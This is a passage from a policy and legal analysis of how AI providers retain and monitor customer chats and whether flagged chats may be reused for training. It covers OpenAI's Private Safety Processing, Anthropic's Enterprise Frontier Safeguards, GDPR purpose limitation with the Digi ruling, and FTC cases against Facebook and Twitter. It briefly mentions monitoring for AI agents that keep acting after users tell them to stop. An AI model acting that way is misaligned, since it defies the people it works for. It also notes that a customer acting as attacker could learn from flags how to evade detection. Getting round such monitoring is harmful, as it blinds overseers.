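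The two columns are compatible because a company can keep a text without training on it. For 30 days, OpenAI keeps a copy of nearly everything an ordinary API customer sends for a chat completion, but it has promised not to train on it. Both entries are defaults. A customer can opt in to sharing data for training, and OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

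The "No" is based on OpenAI's commitment, in force since March 1, 2023, not to use data sent to the API "to train or improve OpenAI models". Read literally, this would be a monitoring-only rule for API customers who have not opted in, like OpenAI's promise to consumers who opt out. The commitment is less clear about the classifier scores in the same logs, because OpenAI's own software produces them. But a score is of little use for training without the text it belongs to.

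OpenAI lets approved customers keep their prompts and responses out of its abuse logs through either of two settings, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. ZDR also stops the main text services from storing responses for the customer's later use. Some other services, such as one that manages stored conversations, still store content under ZDR because they could not work otherwise.

### Private Safety Processing

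Private Safety Processing (PSP) is OpenAI's method for comparing requests over time from customers who do not want its staff to read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the first testers included Microsoft, and that the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

In the version called "ZDR with PSP", prompts and responses first go into storage that the customer controls. In the other version, "Private Retention with PSP", OpenAI stores them in encrypted form. OpenAI wrote in August that the customer would control the encryption keys here and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its developer documentation describes the encryption and rules out human review unless the law requires it, but refers customers to an appendix of the PSP white paper for further details.

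An automated system then checks related exchanges together for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. It also looks for AI agents that continue after the user tells them to stop, so PSP monitors the model as well as the customer. If the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can show OpenAI the relevant text, for example to appeal.

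Several exceptions to ZDR remain. OpenAI still scans images and files when a customer uploads them, and keeps for human review any image that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires AI companies to report such material.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers with prior written notice. It can move them to Private Retention, or to a stricter arrangement called Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. This resembles Anthropic's June rule, except that it applies only to selected customers and flagged content. OpenAI's reassurance that it can continue to offer ZDR therefore has limits, although it is reasonable for a company to want this kind of emergency power.

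By December 2026, PSP was past the preview stage. OpenAI had planned to begin the rollout and publish the white paper in September. OpenAI's documentation, revised since late September, cites the paper and includes a setup guide for customers who store their own data. Customers still need OpenAI's approval, and Private Retention works with only three API services, including the two main ones for generating text. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

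### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg had reported on the plan in August, a day after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy.

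With EFS, a business can store its activity data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. Any flag goes directly to the business, whose staff review it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, as saying that the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection.

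Customers have to choose each protection separately, whether customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys, or fully automated review. Anthropic staff might therefore still review some flags from a business that chose only the storage, although Anthropic describes review by the customer as the default.

Anthropic's announcement is less specific than OpenAI's about what leaves the customer's environment. The flag goes to the customer, but the announcement does not say whether Anthropic receives a copy of it, only its category, or nothing. It also mentions no exception for suspected child abuse images. Anthropic presumably needs one, since OpenAI says the duty to report them also applies to other frontier model providers.

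Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is an overstatement, because under EFS there is a log of the conversation that Anthropic's software reads, whereas under zero data retention there is no log to search later.

EFS was still being rolled out at the end of 2026. Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but after November 9 its *Covered Models* page still said that EFS "will roll out in phases". Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, which has the request form, says the rollout is under way and warns that applying does not guarantee access.

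In the meantime, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. The 30-day rule is still the default, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes too far. But for these businesses Anthropic has temporarily given up the monitoring across requests that it called essential in August, although its classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic may have decided that established businesses are unlikely to misuse the models, or that losing them as customers would hurt it too much. Either explanation suggests that it considers the risk tolerable for some customers, at least for a few months.

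### Whether the provider could still train on the text

Training on customers' text is technically possible under both systems. In every arrangement, the main obstacle is a promise not to do it. The arrangements differ in how much work it would take to break that promise and whether outsiders would notice.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What prevents training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or its cloud partner | A promise, supported by logs of human access |
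| OpenAI's standard API logs | OpenAI | A promise |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, in encrypted form | A promise, and encryption if only the customer can release the keys |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | A promise, and the need to get the text out of the customer's storage |
| EFS with customer-owned storage | The customer | The same |
| Plain ZDR | Nobody at the provider, after the response | A promise to delete, after which there is nothing to train on |

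Under the June rule, the text is already where Anthropic's systems can use it. To train on it, an engineer would need permission and a way around the access controls, but no new technology. If the company changed its policy, it could begin training on the conversations it already had.

Customer-owned storage makes it considerably harder to reuse the data for training. The provider has no store of its own that it could open to training by changing its policy, and a customer can stop further access by revoking the keys. The customer's audit logs would also show an unexpected program or employee reading the files. The weak point is the monitoring software. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that hiding text from a company's employees does not hide it from the company's systems, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. If that software kept a copy of what it read, the customer's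 audit logs would show only the authorised read.

Two technologies could narrow this gap. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation lets a customer verify cryptographically which software is running there. Together they could let a bank confirm that the program reading its logs is the one it approved and that the program sends out only a category and a severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that such tools give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, so the company understands the problem. Tetali also listed unsolved difficulties, including software updates. Detection software needs frequent updates, and each one replaces the program that the customer verified.

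As of the August announcements, neither company had published an independent audit, and the DeepLearning.AI article concluded that customers had "a roadmap, not a guarantee". Audits and other checks on such promises matter for every rule on reuse.

Even ZDR depends on trust, because the provider's computers ordinarily have the prompt in readable form while the model is answering. But to break a ZDR promise, a company would have to secretly store data it had told customers it would not keep, which would be a much bigger decision than training on a database it already has.

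### What detection loses

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared PSP with Anthropic's June rule in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Gogia said Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but hard to verify. It also moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

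Some customers are well placed to do this monitoring themselves. If a thief is using a bank employee's login, the bank is the victim and can ask the employee about the odd requests within minutes, whereas an Anthropic reviewer would have to guess from the text. The bank's staff also have clearance to read the material.

The arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker. Under EFS, the attacker would receive the flag and could learn from it what to avoid next time. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can close the account. Anthropic still enforces its usage policy under EFS, but unless it sees the flags, it will have to rely on checking single requests, the weakness that led to the June rule. Both companies reduce the risk by choosing which customers are eligible.

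Separate storage could also hide attacks spread across several businesses. Suppose a criminal group uses stolen logins at five companies and does a fifth of the work through each. A search within one company's records might find nothing alarming. The provider would need to compare information from all five to connect the cases, and a category and a severity may not be enough to show that they are related.

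The remaining loss is in safety training, because a provider that receives only an alert cannot train a classifier on the attack's wording unless the customer shares it. A bank, for example, has little reason to report an embarrassing incident. In practice, the two systems therefore come close to a monitoring-only rule, whether or not anyone intended one. Providers will probably have to get more of their examples of new attacks from red-teaming and from consumers and smaller businesses, whose conversations they still hold.

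## European purpose-limitation law and the Digi ruling

A company can change its own promises, but in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits new uses of personal data even when the company's terms allow them. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, which includes most flagged chats. A chat is still personal data after the account name is removed if the company can restore the name, as Anthropic can. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with European users through Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland's regulator usually leads in supervising them.

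### The rule and its five factors

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the company takes suitable precautions.

For other new purposes, Article 6(4) provides a test, unless the person has consented to the new use or a law authorises it. The company has to consider at least these five factors:

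1. any link between the original purpose and the new one
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive or concerns criminal offences
4. the possible consequences for the person
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes)

The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6(1). The main candidates are the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with them, and the company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests override them. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, writes in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* that the five-factor test assesses only compatibility and does not itself make a use lawful.

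Lawyers can disagree about whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis. Under recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, it needs none beyond the one that allowed the collection. An AI company might therefore argue that its contract to answer a user's questions also covers compatible training. But training is hardly necessary for answering those questions, so finding a separate basis is safer.

### The test database that Digi forgot

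The leading case on compatible use concerns Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server failure, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database so that it could find and fix the fault. It did not delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security holes to report them, told Digi that its customers' data was accessible and sent one line of the test database as proof. The hole exposed data on around 322,000 people. Digi fixed it, deleted the test database, offered the hacker a reward and reported the breach to Hungary's data protection authority.

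In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forint, about €248,000. It found that Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose, violating both purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), how to interpret the two principles. The CJEU ruled in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

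On purpose limitation, the CJEU mostly favoured Digi. It held that copying data into a new database is "further processing" even if the data never leaves the company, so Digi had to show that the copy was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the data, which was to sign up and serve subscribers. The court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and asked whether the new use departed from what customers could legitimately expect. Testing and repair had such a link because errors in a subscriber database can disrupt customers' paid service. The court left the final decision to the Hungarian court.

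Digi lost on storage limitation because it should have deleted the copy once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors. The CJEU considered it irrelevant that the failure was an oversight. A company has to satisfy both purpose limitation and storage limitation, so a use that begins lawfully can become unlawful if it goes on too long.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation in March 2023 but upheld the one on storage limitation, and that in June the authority imposed a new fine of 80 million forint, partly for poor security. People had known about the security hole, and could have fixed it, for nine years.

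Both parts of the ruling apply naturally to flagged chats. Copying a chat from an abuse log into a training set is further processing, even if the same company holds both. Once training is finished, the company needs a reason to keep the set. It will often have one, because engineers have to retrain classifiers as attackers change their methods. Anthropic's retention period for training data depends partly on how long it needs the data to improve its models, "including future versions". Anthropic could always be planning another version, so a court following *Digi* might want a more definite end point.

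### A flagged chat about self-harm

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot to help with a job application letter. After thirty messages about it, she writes that she has started hurting herself again and that her psychiatrist is away. The chatbot gives her a helpline number, a classifier flags the chat, and a reviewer confirms that she is at risk. The company collected her messages to answer them and to detect misuse and danger. Assume for now that it never mentioned training. It is considering using the chat to train the classifier, which looks for both misuse and users in danger, and also to train its next general model.

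Training the classifier is closely linked to the original purpose, because the company monitors chats partly to notice people in danger and real examples help it do that. A classifier that misses warning signs is also a faulty part of the service, much like Digi's database. For the general model, the answer depends on which original purpose the new use is compared with. Safety monitoring has almost no link to writing better letters or code, so the company's lawyer would start from its other purpose, answering users, and argue that a better model answers them better. That argument has some force, but the AI company would be building a new product, whereas Digi was repairing a service its customers already had.

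The context also favours using her chat to train the classifier. She told the chatbot something she may not have told her family. She can tell from the helpline number that the system noticed what she said, so she might not be surprised that the company uses such chats to improve detection. She would have much less reason to expect her chat to help a model write code. The company could reply that AI firms commonly train on chats and that the press has reported this widely, but many users will not have read the reports.

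The nature of the data weighs against both uses, because the chat describes a mental health crisis. But only training the classifier requires that part. To train a general model, engineers could delete everything after the letter, leaving a job history and perhaps a name. If the company does delete the rest, this factor could favor general training over training the classifier.

The likely consequences also differ. A classifier normally produces only a score, so it cannot repeat what she wrote. A better one might bring help sooner to people like her, though it might also lead staff to read more of their chats. A general model produces text and could repeat details from its training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national regulators agree on common guidance, warns in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in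 a model and that others can sometimes extract it. The chance of this happening to one chat in an enormous training set is small, but the harm to her could be serious. The difference is smaller if the classifier is a fine-tuned language model, as some of Anthropic's are.

Safeguards are easier to arrange for the classifier. Its training set can be fairly small, so the company can replace the names, limit access to a few people, and delete the set on a fixed date. Engineers can also filter names from a general training set, but it is harder to restrict access to data that many teams use, or to delete data they want for later models.

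The classifier would probably pass the test and the general model would probably fail it, though lawyers could disagree about how to weigh the factors. Halász reports that the Budapest court thought meeting even one factor might be enough. A company could then justify almost any training by encrypting the data well. The CJEU told national courts to consider all the circumstances, so other courts may well be stricter.

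They could also disagree about training the general model to respond better to people in crisis. That purpose is as close to the original one as the classifier's is, but the model could repeat what she wrote. They would probably also disagree about the research exemption. The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes privately funded work, so a company could claim the exemption for a study of how models respond to users at risk. The company would find it much harder to claim the exemption for training a commercial chatbot, even if its engineers also published a paper.

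### Health data and suspected offences

Sensitive data must satisfy Article 9 as well as the compatibility test. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The woman's messages about self-harm are clearly health data. The CJEU reads the category broadly, and ruled in 2024 that it includes online orders for non-prescription medicine.

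None of the exceptions fits training well. The company could ask for her explicit consent, but hardly during the crisis. The exception for information a person has made public doesn't apply, because she hasn't made hers public. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is unable to consent. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest require a basis in EU or national law, so the company would have to find a law that covers its classifier. The classifier is harder to justify here than the general model, although it did better on compatibility, because it can't learn to recognise a crisis from a chat with the crisis removed.

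Leaving sensitive chats out of a general training set would not fully solve the problem either. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers an entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item and the company collected it in bulk without being able to separate the items at the time. Read literally, this would prohibit training on almost any large collection of chats unless an exception applied, since some users always mention an illness. AI companies evidently do not read it that way, and the uncertainty is one reason for the EU's proposed reforms.

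Article 10 lets a company process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where a law authorises it. This probably doesn't affect the chat about self-harm, but it could affect the programmer's session that a reviewer labelled an attempted break-in. The company's lawyer could argue that the label records a suspicion and that no court has found an offence. A regulator could answer that the label is meant to record an offence, and that being wrongly labelled a criminal is at least as harmful as being correctly labelled one. British law settles the question by expressly including alleged offences.

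The preamble is more permissive about reporting crimes. According to the text in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a company has a legitimate interest in passing evidence of a possible crime to the authorities, unless a duty of secrecy prevents it. That supports sending the programmer's session to the police, but not training a model on it.

### Legitimate interest in training

AI companies usually rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for processing data that is not sensitive. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites it for training, and for preventing misuse where no law requires OpenAI to act.

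In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB explained how a company can justify this. The company first has to identify an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real. Developing a chatbot and improving threat detection can both qualify, so both kinds of training can pass this step.

Next, the company has to show that it needs the data and cannot achieve its aim in a less intrusive way. This is difficult to show for general training on flagged chats, because the company has plenty of unflagged chats, books and code from which a model can learn to write and program. It is easier to show for a classifier, which needs realistic examples of what it should detect. But if artificial examples worked equally well, the company would have to use those.

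Finally, the company has to balance its interest against the user's, which depends largely on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean users can reasonably expect it. It also points out that indiscriminate collection for AI can make people feel watched and censor themselves, which would be especially harmful if it discouraged someone from asking for help. A company can strengthen its case by offering an unconditional opt-out, masking names, or giving users time to object between collection and training.

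The EDPB's opinion supports the view that a company can have a legitimate interest in training a model, but it does not establish that a company may reuse flagged chats, because it leaves compatible purposes and sensitive data out of its analysis. If a model was trained illegally and still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the illegal training makes later use illegal too. If the company can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it. The company might then keep the benefit of the illegal training, though a regulator could still punish it for that training.

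The best-known European dispute over training on user data in 2025 concerned Meta's plan to use adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction, accepting in preliminary proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The Irish regulator let the plan proceed after Meta improved its notices and objection form, and asked for a later report on how the safeguards were working. The regulator had opened an inquiry in April into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models.

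The Cologne decision helps AI companies less than it might seem, because the court relied on the posts already being public and on users being able to hide them or object. The woman in Lyon has published nothing, and the company would be choosing her chat because it was sensitive.

A user can also object under Article 21 when a company relies on legitimate interest. The user must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Anthropic's policy on training data also states this right. A European whose flagged chats remain available for safety training after an opt-out can therefore still object to that use. Anthropic could plausibly defend using the chats to train a classifier that protects people from serious harm, but a commercial interest in a better coding model would be a much weaker ground,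 especially when the company can train on other data.

### Whether training was a purpose from the start

AI companies have a good reply to much of this. OpenAI lists preventing misuse and improving its services among the purposes for which it uses users' content. If it collected the woman's messages for both purposes, training on them would not be a new purpose, and Article 6(4) would not apply. The CJEU confirmed in *Digi* that compatibility matters only when the later purpose differs from the original one.

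The reply works only if the original purpose was specific enough. Under *Digi*, a company has to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly. In 2013 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, gave "improving users' experience", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. The EDPB now expects a developer to describe the type of model and what it should be able to do, as far as the developer already knows. So stating only "security" or "product improvement" would not be enough.

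OpenAI gives more detail than that. It tells Europeans that, if they have training enabled, it uses their content to make its models more accurate, better at solving their problems, and better in "general capabilities and safety". That is probably specific enough for an ordinary chat, because a user who reads it can understand what will happen and switch training off, though a strict regulator might ask for more. OpenAI still needs a legal basis for the training, and an exception if the content includes health data. In the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it outweighed users' interests when the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

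The reply is weaker for flagged chats if the user has opted out of training. The company can no longer claim that it collected later chats for capability training, so using them for that would be a new purpose. The reply is also weaker for records that the company created only for enforcement, such as a reviewer's label, because using them for capability training would be a new purpose too.

The remaining situation is a chat that the user has deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted content within 30 days, but to protect its services from abuse, it may keep content that led to a ban. If OpenAI trained a general model on that content after the 30 days, it would be using data that it would otherwise have had to delete. Under the reasoning in *Digi*, a court would probably object even if OpenAI had disclosed both abuse prevention and training as purposes at the start, because a company may keep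 data only as long as some continuing purpose requires it.

Anthropic's safety exception avoids part of this problem because it lists its purposes. One of them, improving the detection of harmful content, is fairly specific. Another, "safety research", is closer to the Working Party's example of "future research", and a regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic which research it means.

### The digital omnibus

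The EU may soon make training easier to justify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft from the Council of the EU, through which the member states negotiate, rejected the new article. The draft was stricter than the position of the EU's own data protection authorities, which had supported the article in February on condition that it included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). But the position the Council announced on October 21, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), accepted a version of the article, now numbered 88bis.

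| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Possible, but the law does not mention AI | Stated in Article 88c | Stated in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | The user gives reasons, and the company can override them on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Prohibited unless an exception applies | A new exception for AI | A new exception for data that is there only incidentally |
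| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

The exception for sensitive data would do little to permit training on flagged chats. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's text bars companies from collecting such data deliberately and requires them to delete it when they find it. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A company that trains a classifier on chats about self-harm is deliberately using health data. If it wanted to use the same chats for general training, it would already know from its own flags which ones to delete. The exception would mostly help companies that train on large unsorted collections, where a few mentions of illness remain by accident.

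The new rules on pseudonymised data would also change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the Council's text, pseudonymised data would stop being personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. But the GDPR would still apply to contractors who process chats on a company's behalf, and to a company that can itself identify the users.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that its safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, because a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to balance that interest against the user's. Cornelißen's reading seems better, since the balancing test is part of the legal basis itself. But noyb is probably right that companies would use the article to argue that the balance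 usually favours them.

As these accounts describe them, neither version repeals purpose limitation, so a company would still have to show that training on a flagged chat is compatible with its reason for keeping the chat. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, fears that the rule would weaken in practice if regulators began to presume that extensive reuse for AI is legal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, considers the clarification necessary and supports pairing it with an unconditional right to object, which the Council's text appears to omit. That right would help someone whose flagged chats stay available for training after an opt-out, because the company could not refuse the objection.

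As of December 2026, none of these changes to the GDPR is law. The omnibus's changes to the AI Act, a separate law, took effect in July. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the positions of the groups in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has agreed, so the final text could differ considerably from both proposals.

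### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and its April 2024 version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has nearly the same compatibility test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten this part of UK law and lists some purposes that automatically count as compatible. These include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, but not building better general models. A company could therefore defend training a classifier for self-harm or fraud more easily in the UK than in the EU, if it could show that the training was necessary for one of the listed purposes.

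California's privacy regulations rely more directly on what people expect. A business may use personal information for the original purpose of collection if the consumer would reasonably expect this, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Otherwise it needs consent. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. To judge expectations, regulators consider the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind of information, and how clear and prominent the disclosures were.

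The regulations give two examples for judging compatibility. Using information to repair errors in a service the consumer requested, much as Digi did, has a strong link to the original purpose, while using cloud storage customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service has a weak one. Retraining a classifier that misses dangerous chats resembles the repair. Training the next chatbot falls somewhere between the two examples, since it is a new product but closely related to the one the consumer was using.

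## How US regulators treated security phone numbers used for advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken action against Facebook and Twitter, which asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers to target advertisements. The FTC mainly compared what the companies had told users with what they did, whereas a European regulator would have asked whether advertising was compatible with the original security purpose.

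Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the government's factual claims or legal theory.

### What the companies told users

Facebook began offering two-factor authentication in 2011. Someone logging in from a new device had to enter a password and then a code that Facebook texted to their phone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed for the FTC, Facebook told users on a screen in its mobile app from November 2015 to March 2018 that it needed their phone number to text them security codes. It did not mention advertising on that screen or the ones leading to it.

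In 2018 Facebook's website described the purpose more loosely, saying that adding a number would let the user "reset your password if you ever need to, find friends, and more". The department listed this screen among its examples of inadequate disclosure, so it evidently did not accept that "and more" covered advertising. It gave no figure for how many people Facebook had misled. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook deceived users about the way it used phone numbers, facial recognition*, journalists and academics had found the practice first.

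The case against Twitter is better documented. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), the government counted more than 140 million users who had given Twitter a phone number or email address for one of three security reasons:

| Reason Twitter gave | Counted from | Users, roughly |
|---|---|---|
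| Two-factor authentication | May 2013 | 2 million |
| Getting back into an account after losing the password | June 2015 | 37 million |
| Unlocking an account after suspicious activity | September 2014 | 104 million |

The 104 million users are the closest parallel to people with flagged chats. Twitter's systems had flagged their accounts for suspicious activity or as possibly belonging to returning banned users, and Twitter could then require a phone number or email address before restoring full access. These users had not chosen an optional security feature, and some of them had presumably done nothing wrong.

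### How the matching worked

Twitter let advertisers upload their own lists of phone numbers and email addresses, and matched these with the ones its users had provided. Suppose a woman gives a shoe shop her number when she orders boots, and later gives Twitter the same number to unlock her account. When the shop uploads its customer list, Twitter matches her number and shows her the shop's advertisement in her timeline. A second service did the same with lists from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Matching by email began in January 2014 and by phone number that September.

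The government objected to Twitter's own use of the security numbers for advertising and did not accuse it of giving them to advertisers. This is relevant to AI training because a company can also train on flagged chats without sending them to anyone. Twitter had a strong financial motive, since advertising brought in $2.99 billion of its $3.4 billion revenue in 2019. The practice lasted until at least September 2019, and Twitter disclosed it that October.

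### The penalties

Facebook paid $5 billion under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), all of it as a penalty for violating an earlier FTC order from 2012. Those violations concerned other conduct, such as sharing data with app developers despite users' privacy settings. The FTC alleged the misuse of phone numbers as a separate count under the FTC Act, not as a violation of the 2012 order, so the $5 billion is little guide to the penalty for such misuse.

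Twitter's $150 million penalty is a better guide, because the government alleged that Twitter's use of the phone numbers violated a 2011 order barring it from misrepresenting how well it protected users' private information. The penalty was about $1 per affected user, or about 4% of Twitter's 2019 revenue.

Twitter might have paid no penalty without the 2011 order, because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind (Bloomberg Law, *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe*, 2022). An AI company with no earlier order against it would therefore normally face new duties first, and fines only if it later broke them. Some other laws, including the one on children's online privacy, allow a penalty for a first violation.

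### The duties

The orders barred both companies from advertising with security numbers collected before the orders took effect, unless the company had also obtained the number in some other, honest way. For new numbers, the orders rely on a general ban on misrepresentation, so a company that told users plainly about the advertising could apparently use their numbers for both security and advertising.

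The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) also required Twitter to notify its existing US users and to offer secure login without a phone number. The login requirement addressed the cause of the problem, because people could now protect their accounts without giving Twitter information useful to advertisers.

Twitter also had to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product. If a product posed a material risk, the review had to record the context in which Twitter would collect the data. The order's examples of context include a security setting and a prompt reading "Get Better Ads!" The review also had to identify how that context, the notice to users and any consent limited the use of the data. Twitter then needed safeguards against exceeding those limits, including written promises from the staff who handled the data. Independent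 assessors would check the programme for 20 years and could not rely mainly on management's word.

These duties would fit an AI company well. It would have to record that it kept a chat because of a safety flag, work out which uses that context permitted, and prevent engineers from using the chat in other ways.

### Deception, unfairness and clear disclosure

The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if a company misstates or omits a material fact, meaning one that would matter to people's decisions. The government argued that the use of phone numbers for advertising would have mattered to users deciding whether to provide one. The FTC told businesses it doubted that 140 million people would have provided their details if they had known this.

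In Facebook's case, the government also said that some people might have decided not to use two-factor authentication had they known their phone numbers would be used for advertising. Commercial reuse can therefore make a safety measure less effective, even if the reuse does no direct harm.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test can apply even when a company has been honest, but the government alleged deception in all its counts about phone numbers.

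One count against Twitter was closer to European law because it relied on Twitter's promise to respect purpose limitation. Twitter had publicly committed to Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring Europeans' data to the United States that barred companies from processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection. The government alleged that advertising was incompatible with account security, and that Twitter's claim to follow the framework was therefore false.

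A company that clearly discloses reuse in advance may avoid a deception claim. If Twitter had written "We will use this number to secure your account and to show you advertisements" beside the box, the FTC would have lost most of its case. An AI company could similarly tell users, before they start typing, that it trains general models on flagged chats. The FTC would then probably have to argue unfairness. That would be difficult for the programmer's sixty messages of debugging, because a substantial injury is hard to identify. The argument would be easier to make if a model repeated someone's account of self-harm.

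The FTC would have a plausible case against Anthropic, but a weaker one than it had against Twitter, which had not adequately disclosed the advertising anywhere. In July 2026, Anthropic assured users that they control whether their conversations improve its models. The FTC could argue that this assurance misleads people who never read the safety exception. Anthropic could answer that it had published the exception and that the training serves safety.

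OpenAI would find this kind of defence harder to make, because its opt-out promise has no stated exception for flagged chats. If it trained on flagged chats from users who had opted out, the FTC could directly compare the promise with the practice, much as it did with Twitter.

### Orders on data used to train AI

The FTC has also acted against companies that trained AI on people's photos, voices and home videos. The first case was against Everalbum, a photo storage company. It told users of its Ever app that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, reports that only users in Illinois, Texas and Washington state had a choice, while everyone else had the feature on and could not turn it off. The FTC also accused Everalbum of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

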